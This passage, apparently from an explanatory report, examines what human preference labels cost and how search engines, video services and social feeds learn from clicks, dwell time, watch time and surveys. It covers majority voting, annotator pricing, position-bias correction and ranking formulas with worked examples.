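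Workers bear some of these costs. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the workers' complaints. If a vendor doesn't pay for training, s is zero and the price is lower, but the annotators still spend the time.

### Why quality multiplies the price

Annotators make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to ask several of them and take the majority view. Suppose each picks the better response 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

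0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, five 84%, and nine 90%. Compared with using one annotator, the developer pays three times as much to gain eight percentage points and five times as much to gain 14. One annotator who is right 90% of the time is as accurate as nine who are right 70% of the time, which is one reason to pay for experts.

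A developer can save money by asking two annotators first and a third only if they disagree. This gives the same majority answer as always asking three, and if each annotator is right 70% of the time, the average number needed falls from 3 to 2.42.

Majority voting helps only when annotators are right more than half the time. If laypeople pick the better legal answer 40% of the time, because the worse one sounds more confident, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Voting also doesn't remove a bias that the annotators share, such as a preference for long answers.

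Researchers usually report how often annotators agree, since they rarely know who is right. Two annotators who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they also agree when both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time, they agree only 58% of the time. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, if every comparison has a right answer and mistakes are independent. Many comparisons have no right answer, and then disagreement may reflect a difference in taste.

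*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) tested several labelling methods against reference labels that people had carefully verified. Annotators working without language models matched the reference labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched them on 75% and 63%. The best combination, in which language models saw similar examples that people had already labelled, reached 93% and 84%. People had used search engines and language models to produce the reference labels, so the test may favour methods that use the same tools.

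Close comparisons are the hardest to label. When Meta collected preference data for its Llama 2 model in 2023, it asked annotators how much better the preferred response was. Its safety reward model matched their choice on 94% of the safety comparisons they marked "significantly better", but on only 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. As models improve and their worst mistakes disappear, annotators probably face more close comparisons, so the same money may buy less information.

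### Published prices

The lowest recent price comes from Skywork AI, where Liu and colleagues estimated that each human-labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Each judgement took between ten seconds and five minutes. They kept costs down by employing fewer than 20 annotators, having some authors label pairs without pay, and using language models to check many factual answers in advance, which reduced reading time. The work still took about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week.

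Their results also show that a large amount of cheap data can be almost worthless. They trained reward models on preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best previous open reward model, which was nearly nine times the size of theirs. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's worth. The finding doesn't show that 12 million ratings from real users would be useless, because over 99% of the public pairs contained text written by language models.

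The reward model also improved more when annotators checked the pairs more carefully. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised its average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had written guidance for each pair, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. Paying annotators to check answers carefully may therefore be better value than paying for a larger number of quick judgements.

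Older prices are mainly of historical interest. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used 2023 prices to compare the cost of human labels with that of labels from a language model. Google Cloud charged about $0.11 per 50 words for human classification, and a post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label cost about $0.67. At GPT-4's prices, a language model label cost $0.06, including a second judgment of each pair with the order reversed to cancel any bias toward the summary shown first. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the model.

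For Llama 2, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that they cost about $8 million, or about $5.60 each. This corrects an earlier estimate of $20 million, which was based on mistaking prompts for turns of a conversation. The annotators also wrote the prompts, which takes longer than just judging answers. Interconnects put the whole project at $20 million to $45 million, so preference data would account for 18% to 40% of it. These costs are an outsider's estimates, not Meta's figures.

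Preference data goes out of date as the language model changes, so a developer has to keep buying it. Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches for this reason.

Lambert says a typical small contract costs around $500,000, with data delivered over six weeks. At the prices in the table, that would buy about 149,000 casual judgements or 5,200 legal ones. But the price per comparison doesn't account for waste. The buyer often discards much of the early work while the two sides refine the instructions, and a team without a working training process may get little from the rest. Lambert thinks companies probably waste millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model.

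### The market for expert data

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment company that used AI interviews to match engineers with technology companies. It changed course when AI developers kept asking it to find professionals who could produce training data. According to 茄子, its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, and about 91% came from companies that build AI models. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

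Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a customer pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar a contractor receives. The company expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. At that margin, the customer would pay about $2.27 per dollar of contractor pay. Prices could then rise by half without any annotator earning more, though competition from vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI may prevent this.

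Advertised pay depends heavily on the platform, even within one field. AITraining.jobs compares each platform's median rate:

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 an hour | $180 an hour |
| Law | $20 an hour | $141 an hour |
| Finance and accounting | $18 an hour | $180 an hour |
| Software and IT | $30 an hour | $110 an hour |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains part of the gap. But across law, medicine and finance roles open to Americans, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. The adverts don't show how many hours of work a person will get.

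Annotators with scarce skills earn the highest rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, lists hourly rates of up to $400 for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

Few people earn such rates full-time. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to the 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). Two-thirds of Mercor's revenue for the half-year, divided among 30,000 people over 26 weeks, is about $525 each per week, or less than ten hours' work at $55 an hour. One writer in the feature joined a project that stopped after two days and was then cancelled.

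Annotation now involves more than choosing between two responses. On the writer's first project, hundreds of people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then detailed criteria for judging any answer. A single task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. As 凤凰网 explains, training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough for much professional work. Software was an exception because a computer can test whether code runs. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write criteria for judging them.

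A set of criteria costs more than a comparison but can cost much less per response. If a lawyer spends three hours writing one at $141 an hour, it costs about $635 with the vendor's margin, as much as six or seven legal comparisons. A comparison covers only two responses, but a language model can apply the criteria to any number of responses to the same question, including those from later models. Over 10,000 responses, the lawyer's work would cost about six cents per response. The saving depends on the language model applying the criteria correctly and on the lawyer including everything that matters.

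### AI judges and checkable tasks

Some comparisons need no annotator. In *Lecture 8*, part of a 2026 course, Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. The developer generates one response with that instruction and one without, and a few lines of code confirm which of them complies. Developers can similarly pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. The label is free, although somebody has to write the problem and the check. The method works only for what code can check, which excludes the quality of the ocean description.

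AI judges can assess such qualities, and in some experiments they have replaced human annotators entirely. Lee and colleagues trained one set of models on human preferences and another on a language model's preferences, then asked people to evaluate the responses. People preferred the two sets equally often for summaries, and their preferences did not differ significantly for helpful conversation. When the aim was to avoid harmful responses, people judged 88% of responses harmless from the models trained on AI preferences, against 76% from those trained on human preferences.

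Small differences in label quality still mattered. Better instructions raised the AI judge's agreement with people from 76% to 78% on summaries, and evaluators then preferred the resulting model 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues needed human labels to measure that agreement and to know which instructions to use.

The Skywork results are less favourable to AI judges. When Liu and colleagues used language models alone to filter preference pairs, the reward model's score rose by only 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. But Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels could match ordinary human ones on fairly simple tasks, while Liu and colleagues were trying to improve a reward model that was already good. Both studies also used language models well behind those of late 2026, so current judges may do better.

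The Skywork researchers got the best value by using human labels to guide the cheaper ones. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and language models and reward models used those to select and correct tens of millions more. For budgeting, the researchers suggest $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label that draws on human examples, and $0.01 per pair for large-scale filtering. With $50,000, a developer could spend $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on processing more than a million further pairs.

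### Do scarce ratings make annotation expensive?

The price of an annotator's judgement depends on how long it takes, not on the share of users who rate responses. The legal comparison is expensive because it takes a lot of a lawyer's time.

Scarce user ratings could raise the price of annotation indirectly, by making more companies compete for the same annotators. This probably happens at times, since Lambert reports that vendors are short of workers and that customers have to book mathematics and coding specialists weeks ahead. But user ratings would relieve that shortage only if they could replace the specialists' work. They might do so for a casual email, but most users can't tell which answer is right when the task is a difficult proof or a contract.

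OpenAI's behaviour is good evidence that a shortage of ratings is not the main reason for buying judgements. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, yet OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to assess responses to real users' prompts, according to leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). Each contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several responses. The instructions ask for answers that are accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and contractors train the chatbot to flatter users less. OpenAI is paying for judgements that follow its own standards, and more ratings from users wouldn't supply these because some users like being flattered.

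Companies pay for ordinary people's preferences when they can't easily collect them. Arena, the comparison site formerly called LMArena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell A/B tests to businesses, according to Lambert. Its visitors are not paid to vote, so the price reflects the value of its audience rather than the cost of their time.

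A small company whose chatbot collects ten hearts a day would need 27 years to collect 100,000. Buying 100,000 casual comparisons, with one annotator for each, would cost about $336,000 at the price of $3.36 worked out above. Without enough ratings, the company has to buy comparisons or make do with AI labels, but the shortage has little effect on the price of each comparison.

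## How search engines learn from clicks

Search engines can collect comparisons between results without asking users for ratings or paying annotators. A results page typically lists ten links, and a user who clicks on one has often passed over others.

### From a click to a preference

Suppose someone searches for a bicycle repair guide, skips the first two results and clicks on the third. The click suggests that this user preferred the third result to the first two. Joachims argued in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) that it doesn't show that the third result is relevant and the other two aren't. The third result may be poor and only the best of those the user saw, while a much better guide sits at position 40, where hardly anyone looks.

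Joachims's general rule is to prefer each clicked result to every unclicked result above it. If a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7, the rule gives five preferences: 3 over 2, and 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6. It gives none for the click on result 1, which has nothing above it.

Joachims used data from an older search engine at Carnegie Mellon University to show that clicks don't provide an absolute score. The search engine had been tested with three ranking methods that people judged to be very different in quality, yet the average position of users' clicks was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3. Users apparently clicked on the most promising links they saw, even if none were good.

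His ranking function gives each result a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as how closely the title matches the query. Training looks for weights that satisfy as many of the recorded preferences as possible:

score(clicked result) ≥ score(skipped result) + 1

As in a reward model, only the difference between two scores matters. The weights apply to features rather than to particular web pages, so the function can also rank results for queries nobody has made before.

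Joachims tested the method with Striver, a search engine he built that combined results from Google and four competitors. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it for their ordinary searches. After three weeks he had 260 queries with at least one click, and he trained a ranking function on them.

He then compared the new function with Google by interleaving their rankings. Striver merged the two into one list so that users saw almost equally many of each ranking's top links, however far down they read. Users couldn't tell which ranking a link came from. They clicked on more of the new function's links for 29 queries and on more of Google's for 13. For the other 46 queries, they clicked equally often on both or not at all.

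The comparison was slightly unfair to Google, because the new function used Google's ranking as one of its inputs and could also draw on the other four engines. But the function also beat a simple merger of the five engines, by 21 queries to 9, so the clicks had improved the ranking. It had learned, for example, to favour CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, which suited this group of users.

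### Position bias

Joachims's rule assumes that users saw the results they skipped. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. Before clicking on the third result, students had looked at the first 74% of the time and the second 83% of the time, but at the fourth only 48% of the time. Users have therefore usually rejected the unclicked results above their click, but may never have seen those below it.

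The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Perhaps Google had simply put the better result first, so for some students in a second group, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked.

The table combines the normal and swapped lists. It covers searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results and the judges thought one of the two was better.

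| Result the judges thought better | Clicked only on the first | Clicked only on the second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |

The first result got more clicks with both the normal and the swapped lists. If position made no difference, the second row would mirror the first, but students chose the first result in 15 of 24 cases even though the judges thought the second was better. The numbers are small, since this round had only 22 students.

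People tend to click more on items shown higher or first, whatever their quality. This position bias has at least two causes: people often don't see results further down, and they trust the search engine to put the best ones at the top.

Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results. When the researchers reversed the list, students clicked on worse links. The links they chose from the top five positions had an average rank of 3.3 in the judges' ordering, compared with 2.7 for students who saw the other lists.

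Preferences between clicked and skipped results were much more reliable. In the first round they matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. Reordering the list did not significantly reduce the accuracy. When judges assessed the web pages themselves, rather than just the summaries on the results page, agreement was 78%, compared with 86% between judges.

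Other ways of interpreting clicks were less reliable. One was to assume that a user who clicks twice prefers the later choice because the earlier one disappointed them. In the second round, this matched the judges only 47% of the time, about as often as chance. Another was to assume that users prefer a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it. This seemed to be 84% accurate in the first round, but Joachims and colleagues calculated that it would score 62% even if users always clicked the first result.

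Rewording a search can also reveal a preference. If someone ignores all the results for "jaguar speed", then tries "jaguar animal top speed" and clicks on a link, that link was probably better than the ones they ignored. Radlinski and Joachims used such sequences as training data in *Query Chains*. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that preferences inferred across reworded queries were also accurate.

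### Correcting for position

Preferences for clicked results over skipped ones always favour a lower result over a higher one, so each contradicts the order the search engine chose. An algorithm trained only on these preferences tends to reverse the ranking. In 2002, Joachims guarded against this by adding artificial preferences for clicked results over randomly chosen ones.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used a more principled correction called inverse propensity weighting. They start from a simple model of a click:

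chance of a click = chance that the user looks at that position × chance that they click once they have looked

If p(k) is the chance that a user looks at position k, each click at that position counts 1/p(k) times. When only one user in five looks at a position, a click there counts as five, to make up for the users who never saw the result.

Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. All of them look at result A, in first place, and 200 click on it. Only 200 people (20%) look at result B, in fifth place, and 60 click on it. A gets more than three times as many clicks, but B is the better result because 30% of the people who looked at it clicked, compared with 20% for A. The weighted counts, which divide each result's clicks by the share of people who looked at it, are 200 / 1 = 200 for A and 60 / 0.2 = 300 for B.

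The method compares possible new rankings by where they would put the results that people clicked on:

cost = (1/n) × sum over all clicks of [position in the new ranking / p(position where the user clicked)]

Here n is the number of searches, and a lower value is better. Keeping A first and B fifth gives (200 × 1 + 300 × 5) / 1,000 = 1.7. Swapping them gives (200 × 5 + 300 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.3, so the method puts B first. Without the weights, the values would be 0.5 and 1.06, and A would stay on top.

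The search engine can't record where users look, but it can estimate p(k) by occasionally swapping the top result with a lower one. If the same result gets 100 clicks per 1,000 searches in first place and 20 in fifth place, then p(5) is about a fifth of p(1). These ratios are enough, because multiplying every p(k) by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

Joachims and colleagues tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. They ran the swaps for a week and trained on about 7,200 clicks from three weeks of use. In interleaved tests, the corrected ranking beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries and lost on 48. It also beat a ranking trained on the same clicks without the correction, by 95 queries to 60.

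In simulations, extra clicks barely improved the uncorrected ranking, because more data doesn't remove a bias. With more clicks, the corrected ranking approached the performance of one trained on a full set of human labels. But the uncorrected ranking did better when there were few clicks, because the correction gives so much weight to a handful of clicks in low positions. Capping the weights reduces this problem.

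In principle, the same method could correct for selection bias in chatbot ratings. In the earlier example of selective rating, dividing the 80 positive ratings by their rating rate of 0.1% and the 100 negative ones by 0.5% recovers the true totals of 80,000 satisfactory and 20,000 unsatisfactory responses. But the developer would have to know both rates. A search engine can measure the effect of position by changing positions at random, whereas a chatbot company can't decide at random which users are satisfied.

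### Dwell time

A click shows that a result looked promising, but the page may still be useless. Search engines therefore also measure dwell time, which is how long a user stays on a page after opening it. A user who returns to the results after four seconds has probably opened the wrong page.

A common rule counts a click as satisfied if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. Researchers usually trace it to a 2005 study by Fox and colleagues at Microsoft, who compared what searchers did with how satisfied they said they were.

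Google has used the same kind of evidence. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes a document from the US antitrust case against Google that defines the company's click signal, at least historically, by how long users stayed on a page before returning to the results. The site's *New Court Docs* quotes a court document that lists how quickly users click back and how long they hover over a link among the data Google collects.

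The 30-second rule misclassifies many visits. Someone checking a pharmacy's opening hours may be satisfied in five seconds, and someone reading a forum thread may take three minutes to find that it doesn't answer their question. Slow readers also spend longer on a page whether or not it is good.

Studies of reading time also conflict. In Morita and Shinoda's study, newsgroup readers spent longer on articles that interested them. But according to Joachims and colleagues, Kelly and Belkin found in 2004 that reading time did not indicate relevance when people were searching, because it varied so much between people and tasks.

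Averaging over many users helps with slow readers, since every page probably gets some. It doesn't help with pages that give quick answers, because nearly everyone leaves them early.

Dwell time is useless when a user doesn't click. A user who wants to know what year a bridge opened can read it in the summary under a link and leave. The search engine's record of that visit may look the same as the record of a user who gave up.

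### How much behaviour improves a ranking

In *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (2006), Agichtein, Brill and Dumais of Microsoft used eight weeks of data, about 12 million interactions, from users of a major search engine who had agreed to share it. For each query and result, they calculated the average time users spent on the page instead of setting a fixed cutoff for dwell time. They also compared the number of clicks with the number predicted by the result's position, and calculated many other measures. To allow for users who don't need to click, they included the number of words the query shared with the result's title and summary.

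They got the clicks for free but paid human judges to label more than 83,000 results for 3,000 queries. A model learned from these labels which patterns of behaviour went with good results.

The researchers added the behavioural data to two ranking systems. The simple one used the text of each page and the links to it. The full one used hundreds of features and was similar to what a major search engine was using at the time. The table shows how often the top result was relevant.

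| Ranking system and queries | Without behaviour | With behaviour | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, queries with behavioural data | 52.5% | 68.7% | 31% |
| Full, queries with behavioural data | 63.2% | 69.3% | 10% |
| Simple, all queries | 50.3% | 62.0% | 23% |
| Full, all queries | 59.7% | 62.9% | 5% |

The 31% in the first row is the paper's headline result, but fewer than half of the test queries had any behavioural data. The last row is a better guide to what a well-developed search engine stood to gain, which was about three more relevant top results per 100 queries. That is still a substantial improvement for an already heavily tuned system. Behavioural data also compensated for much of the simple system's missing engineering, since over all queries the simple system with this data did slightly better than the full system without it.

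Clicks accounted for only part of the gain. Moving clicked results to the top of the simple system's list, with the most-clicked first, raised its score from 50.3% to 57.7%. Using all the behavioural measures to reorder the list raised the score to 60.5%.

Most of the improvement came from queries that the simple system had handled badly. On queries it already handled well, behavioural data made the ranking worse on average. Agichtein and colleagues suggest that many of these queries were searches for one particular website. In such searches, most people want the obvious result, and the few who click further down are looking for something else.

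### Google's Navboost

The best public evidence of how a large search engine uses clicks is sworn testimony from the US antitrust case against Google. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records the cross-examination of Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, on 18 October 2023. The court later ruled on remedies in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

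Nayak confirmed that Navboost, a system dating from around 2005, stores which results people clicked for past queries. It covers all queries from the previous 13 months. Until 2017 it covered 18 months, and Google ran experiments before shortening the period. Nayak didn't consider the change especially important, which suggests that the oldest five months of clicks added little.

Google first uses its index to find tens of thousands of pages that match the words in a query. Navboost and other signals, such as location and the links between pages, reduce these to a few hundred. Machine learning systems then adjust the order, and those that need more computation process only the top results. RankBrain, for instance, processes only the top 20 or 30.

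The government's lawyer suggested several times that Google narrowed down the pages mainly with Navboost. Nayak replied that it was only one factor, since many pages have no clicks. He had a reason to play down user data, because the government was arguing that it gave Google an advantage over competitors. But Navboost plainly has little information about a page that nobody has clicked on.

Navboost keeps separate data for different places, and for phones and desktop computers, because the same search can call for different results. In an example from a 2014 internal newsletter, desktop users who searched for "Norton Pub" wanted a publishing company, while phone users wanted a pub. The first and third most-clicked results on phones were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which was little use to someone in California. Dividing the data this way makes it more relevant but leaves fewer clicks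 in each group.

Google also has about 16,000 paid raters around the world, who score the results for standard sets of queries. Nayak said a typical set has 15,000 queries. An engineer with an idea for a better ranking can test it on one of these sets, and raters score only the results they haven't scored before, which reduces the work each test requires. According to a chart shown in court, there were 616,386 such experiments. Raters can also compare the old and new rankings side by side, and Google runs interleaved tests in which users' clicks show which ranking they prefer.

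Clicks come from users, who know what they meant by a query and may have years of experience with the subject, while a rater has a few minutes to understand it. But raters can assess pages that nobody has clicked on, and new rankings before any user sees them. Nayak accepted that a change with high scores from raters might not help users, but said that on the whole the scores matched usefulness well, and that people searched more when the scores improved.

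Google also trains two ranking models, RankBrain and RankEmbed BERT, on clicks and queries, then fine-tunes them on raters' scores. Nayak agreed that RankBrain couldn't learn from the raters' data alone, because that data can't substitute for what users do. Google still pays thousands of raters, even though it has 13 months of clicks from all its users.

Internal documentation for Google's search software leaked in May 2024. It lists fields such as "goodClicks", "badClicks" and "lastLongestClicks", which suggest that Google separates clicks that satisfied users from clicks that disappointed them, probably by dwell time. This is weaker evidence than Nayak's sworn testimony, because the field names don't show which fields Google still uses or how much they affect the ranking.

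### When clicks are informative

Clicks are useful in search partly because a results page shows several options at once, so a click on one result is also evidence about the others. If a search engine showed only one result, a click would mean that the user thought it worth opening, but there would be no skipped result to compare it with.

Clicking also takes time and effort. The user has to leave the results for a page that may be useless, so most people read the summaries first. The students in the eye-tracking study made only 0.8 clicks per query when they saw Google's normal results. If opening a page took no time or effort, they might have opened all ten, and their clicks would have revealed very little.

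Search engines also benefit when many people make the same query, because one person's click may be a mistake or reflect an unusual need. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, about 300 people must look at each result to reliably tell a 20% click rate from a 30% one. If only a fifth of users look at the fifth result, that takes about 1,500 searches. A popular query reaches that number quickly, but Agichtein and colleagues reported that more than half of web queries were unique, and a system that only memorises clicks has no data for those.

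A search engine can learn from clicks even when queries don't repeat, by learning which features make a result worth clicking on. The weighting method that Joachims and colleagues developed doesn't need any query to occur twice, although it still needs many clicks in total. It suits searches of a person's own email, where few queries repeat and a company can't easily pay strangers to read the messages and judge the results.

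## How video, shopping and social platforms learn from watching and dwell time

Someone who clicks on the third search result has usually seen the first two and passed over them. Video services and online shops often have no such evidence about the things a user didn't choose. Someone who has never watched a film may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

### Separating preference from confidence

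*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender system for a digital television service. The researchers couldn't ask viewers for ratings, so they had only records of what each household watched. A model trained on the watched programmes alone would have almost no examples of dislike, and could fit the data by predicting that everyone likes everything.

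They therefore treated every unwatched programme as a very weak sign of dislike. Each pairing of a viewer with a programme gets two numbers. The preference, p, is 1 if the viewer has watched any of the programme and 0 if they haven't. The confidence, c, is the weight that this guess receives in training:

c = 1 + α × r

Here r is the number of times the viewer watched the programme, and α sets how fast confidence grows. The researchers found that α = 40 worked well.

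| Viewing record | r | Preference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Watched 70% of it | 0.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Watched it twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |

If someone watches something repeatedly, a platform can be more confident that they like it, but can't conclude that they like it more. A viewer may watch their favourite film only once and a series they merely quite like every week. Repeat viewing mainly makes it less likely that they watched by accident.

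The model describes each viewer and each programme with a list of numbers. To predict a preference, it multiplies the two lists together item by item and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers to minimise the total error over all pairings, where the error for each one is

c × (p − predicted preference)²

A penalty also keeps the numbers small. If the model predicts 0.6 for a programme the viewer has never watched, the error is 1 × 0.6² = 0.36. If it predicts 0.6 for one they have watched twice, the error is 81 × 0.4² = 12.96. Predicting that a viewer would like an unfamiliar programme, because similar viewers watched it, therefore adds little to the total error.

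Hu and colleagues trained the model on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes, then ranked some 17,000 programmes for each household. They tested the rankings on the following week, leaving out anything the household had already watched. The programmes people went on to watch were on average 8.35% of the way down the list. A list ordered by popularity scored 16.46%, and a random one would score 50%. Confidence levels accounted for part of the improvement. Removing them from a slightly smaller version of the model worsened the score from 8.56% to 10.49%.

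Viewing records are also noisy, since people fall asleep with the television on. The researchers therefore gave less weight to each successive programme watched without a change of channel, so the third counted half and the fifth hardly at all. They also noted that their test rewards the model for predicting what people will watch anyway, whereas a recommender is supposed to help them find things they would have missed.

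Online shops can use the same method with purchases instead of viewing. But a purchase may be a gift, and someone who buys coffee every month and a bicycle once doesn't necessarily prefer the coffee. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, named Amazon and Netflix as leaders in using recommendations and noted that matrix factorization models can include confidence levels. *Fast Adaptively Weighted Matrix Factorization for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2020) still called low-confidence negatives popular and effective, but warned that hand-set weights can introduce bias.

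### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube chooses which videos appear on a user's homepage, so it knows which ones the user could have clicked. A video the user passed over is better evidence of dislike than one that never appeared, though position bias still applies.

Clicks proved a poor measure of whether people liked a video. According to VideoNuze, ranking by views encouraged creators to use misleading tactics such as racy thumbnails, because a click raised the view count even if the viewer left immediately. In a post about its recommendation system, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match who keeps opening videos of fans talking about it, each of which counted as a view even though it wasn't what the person wanted.

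YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Some of the lost views were probably failed attempts like the ones in the Wimbledon example, which viewers wouldn't miss, though the company presents the drop as a sacrifice it made for viewers.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) explains how the system worked a few years later. One neural network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second ranked them. YouTube had thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and surveys, but the researchers trained the first network on what people watched because there was far more of that data, especially for obscure videos. They took the same number of examples from each user so that a few heavy viewers wouldn't dominate.

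The second network estimated expected watch time, which is the average time users spend watching a video when YouTube shows it to them, counting zero when they don't click. The table compares two invented videos.

| | Misleading thumbnail | Accurate thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 60 | 20 |
| Average viewing after a click | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total watch time | 30 minutes | 100 minutes |
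| Watch time each time shown | 0.030 minutes | 0.100 minutes |

The misleading video gets three times as many clicks, but the accurate one gets more than three times as much watch time.

To estimate this number, Covington and colleagues adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, or the ratio of clicks to non-clicks, which is 20 to 980 for the accurate video. The researchers instead weighted each click by the minutes of viewing that followed and gave each non-click a weight of 1. The 20 clicks then count as 100, and the odds become 100/980, or 0.102, very close to the true figure of 0.100.

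The general argument is short. If YouTube shows videos N times and gets k clicks, with watch times T, then

learned odds = (sum of T) / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns the top into the expected watch time, E[T], and the bottom into 1 − P, where P is the share of showings that lead to a click:

learned odds = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T] × (1 + P)

When P is small, this is nearly E[T]. At a click rate of 2%, the estimate is about 2% too high. At a click rate of 50%, it would be twice the true value.

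Covington and colleagues tested the ranking on pairs of videos, one clicked and one not. They measured error by how much watch time belonged to clicked videos that the model had ranked below the unclicked ones. Weighting all examples equally increased this error by 4.1%. The result is unsurprising because the test measured what the weighted model was trained to predict, and it doesn't show that viewers were happier.

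Like dwell time in search, watch time undervalues anything that helps people quickly, such as a two-minute video on fixing a dripping tap. People also sometimes regret what they watch. The YouTube post describes staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

### Using a few surveys to predict everyone's answers

YouTube now also asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so the company trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would respond. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

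Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Facebook's short videos in more detail. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It gets thousands of answers a day, far too few to cover every user and video.

Meta has a large model that predicts behaviour, such as whether someone will like a video. Meta feeds those predictions into a small second model, which learns how they relate to survey answers. The small model doesn't have to learn about users and videos from scratch, so it needs much less data. It can then estimate how a user would answer about a video they were never surveyed about.

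| Compared with users' survey answers | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos judged a good match that really were | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Good matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

More than half of the videos that Meta's earlier rules counted as matching a user's interests did not match them, according to the user. The new model is better but still wrong about more than a third of the videos it identifies as matches.

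Behavioural data covers every user, and the surveys show what the behaviour means. Surveying users at random avoids some of the selection bias in ordinary ratings, but many people ignore the survey, so Meta weights the answers to correct for this. The weighting can correct only for differences between respondents and non-respondents that Meta can observe.

### Combining predictions into one score

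Feeds usually rank posts by several predictions at once. TikTok's system reportedly predicted in 2021 how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) also describes a combination of predictions, some from behaviour and some from surveys. The usual formula is

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

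X, formerly Twitter, has published the weights its ranking formula gives to user actions. In the 2023 formula, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. X published newer weights in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which analyses the newer code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post.

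Here is how three of those weights would apply to some invented posts:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.098 |
| Political insult | 4% | 4% | 0.05% | 0.103 |
| Harsher insult | 4% | 4% | 0.1% | −0.014 |

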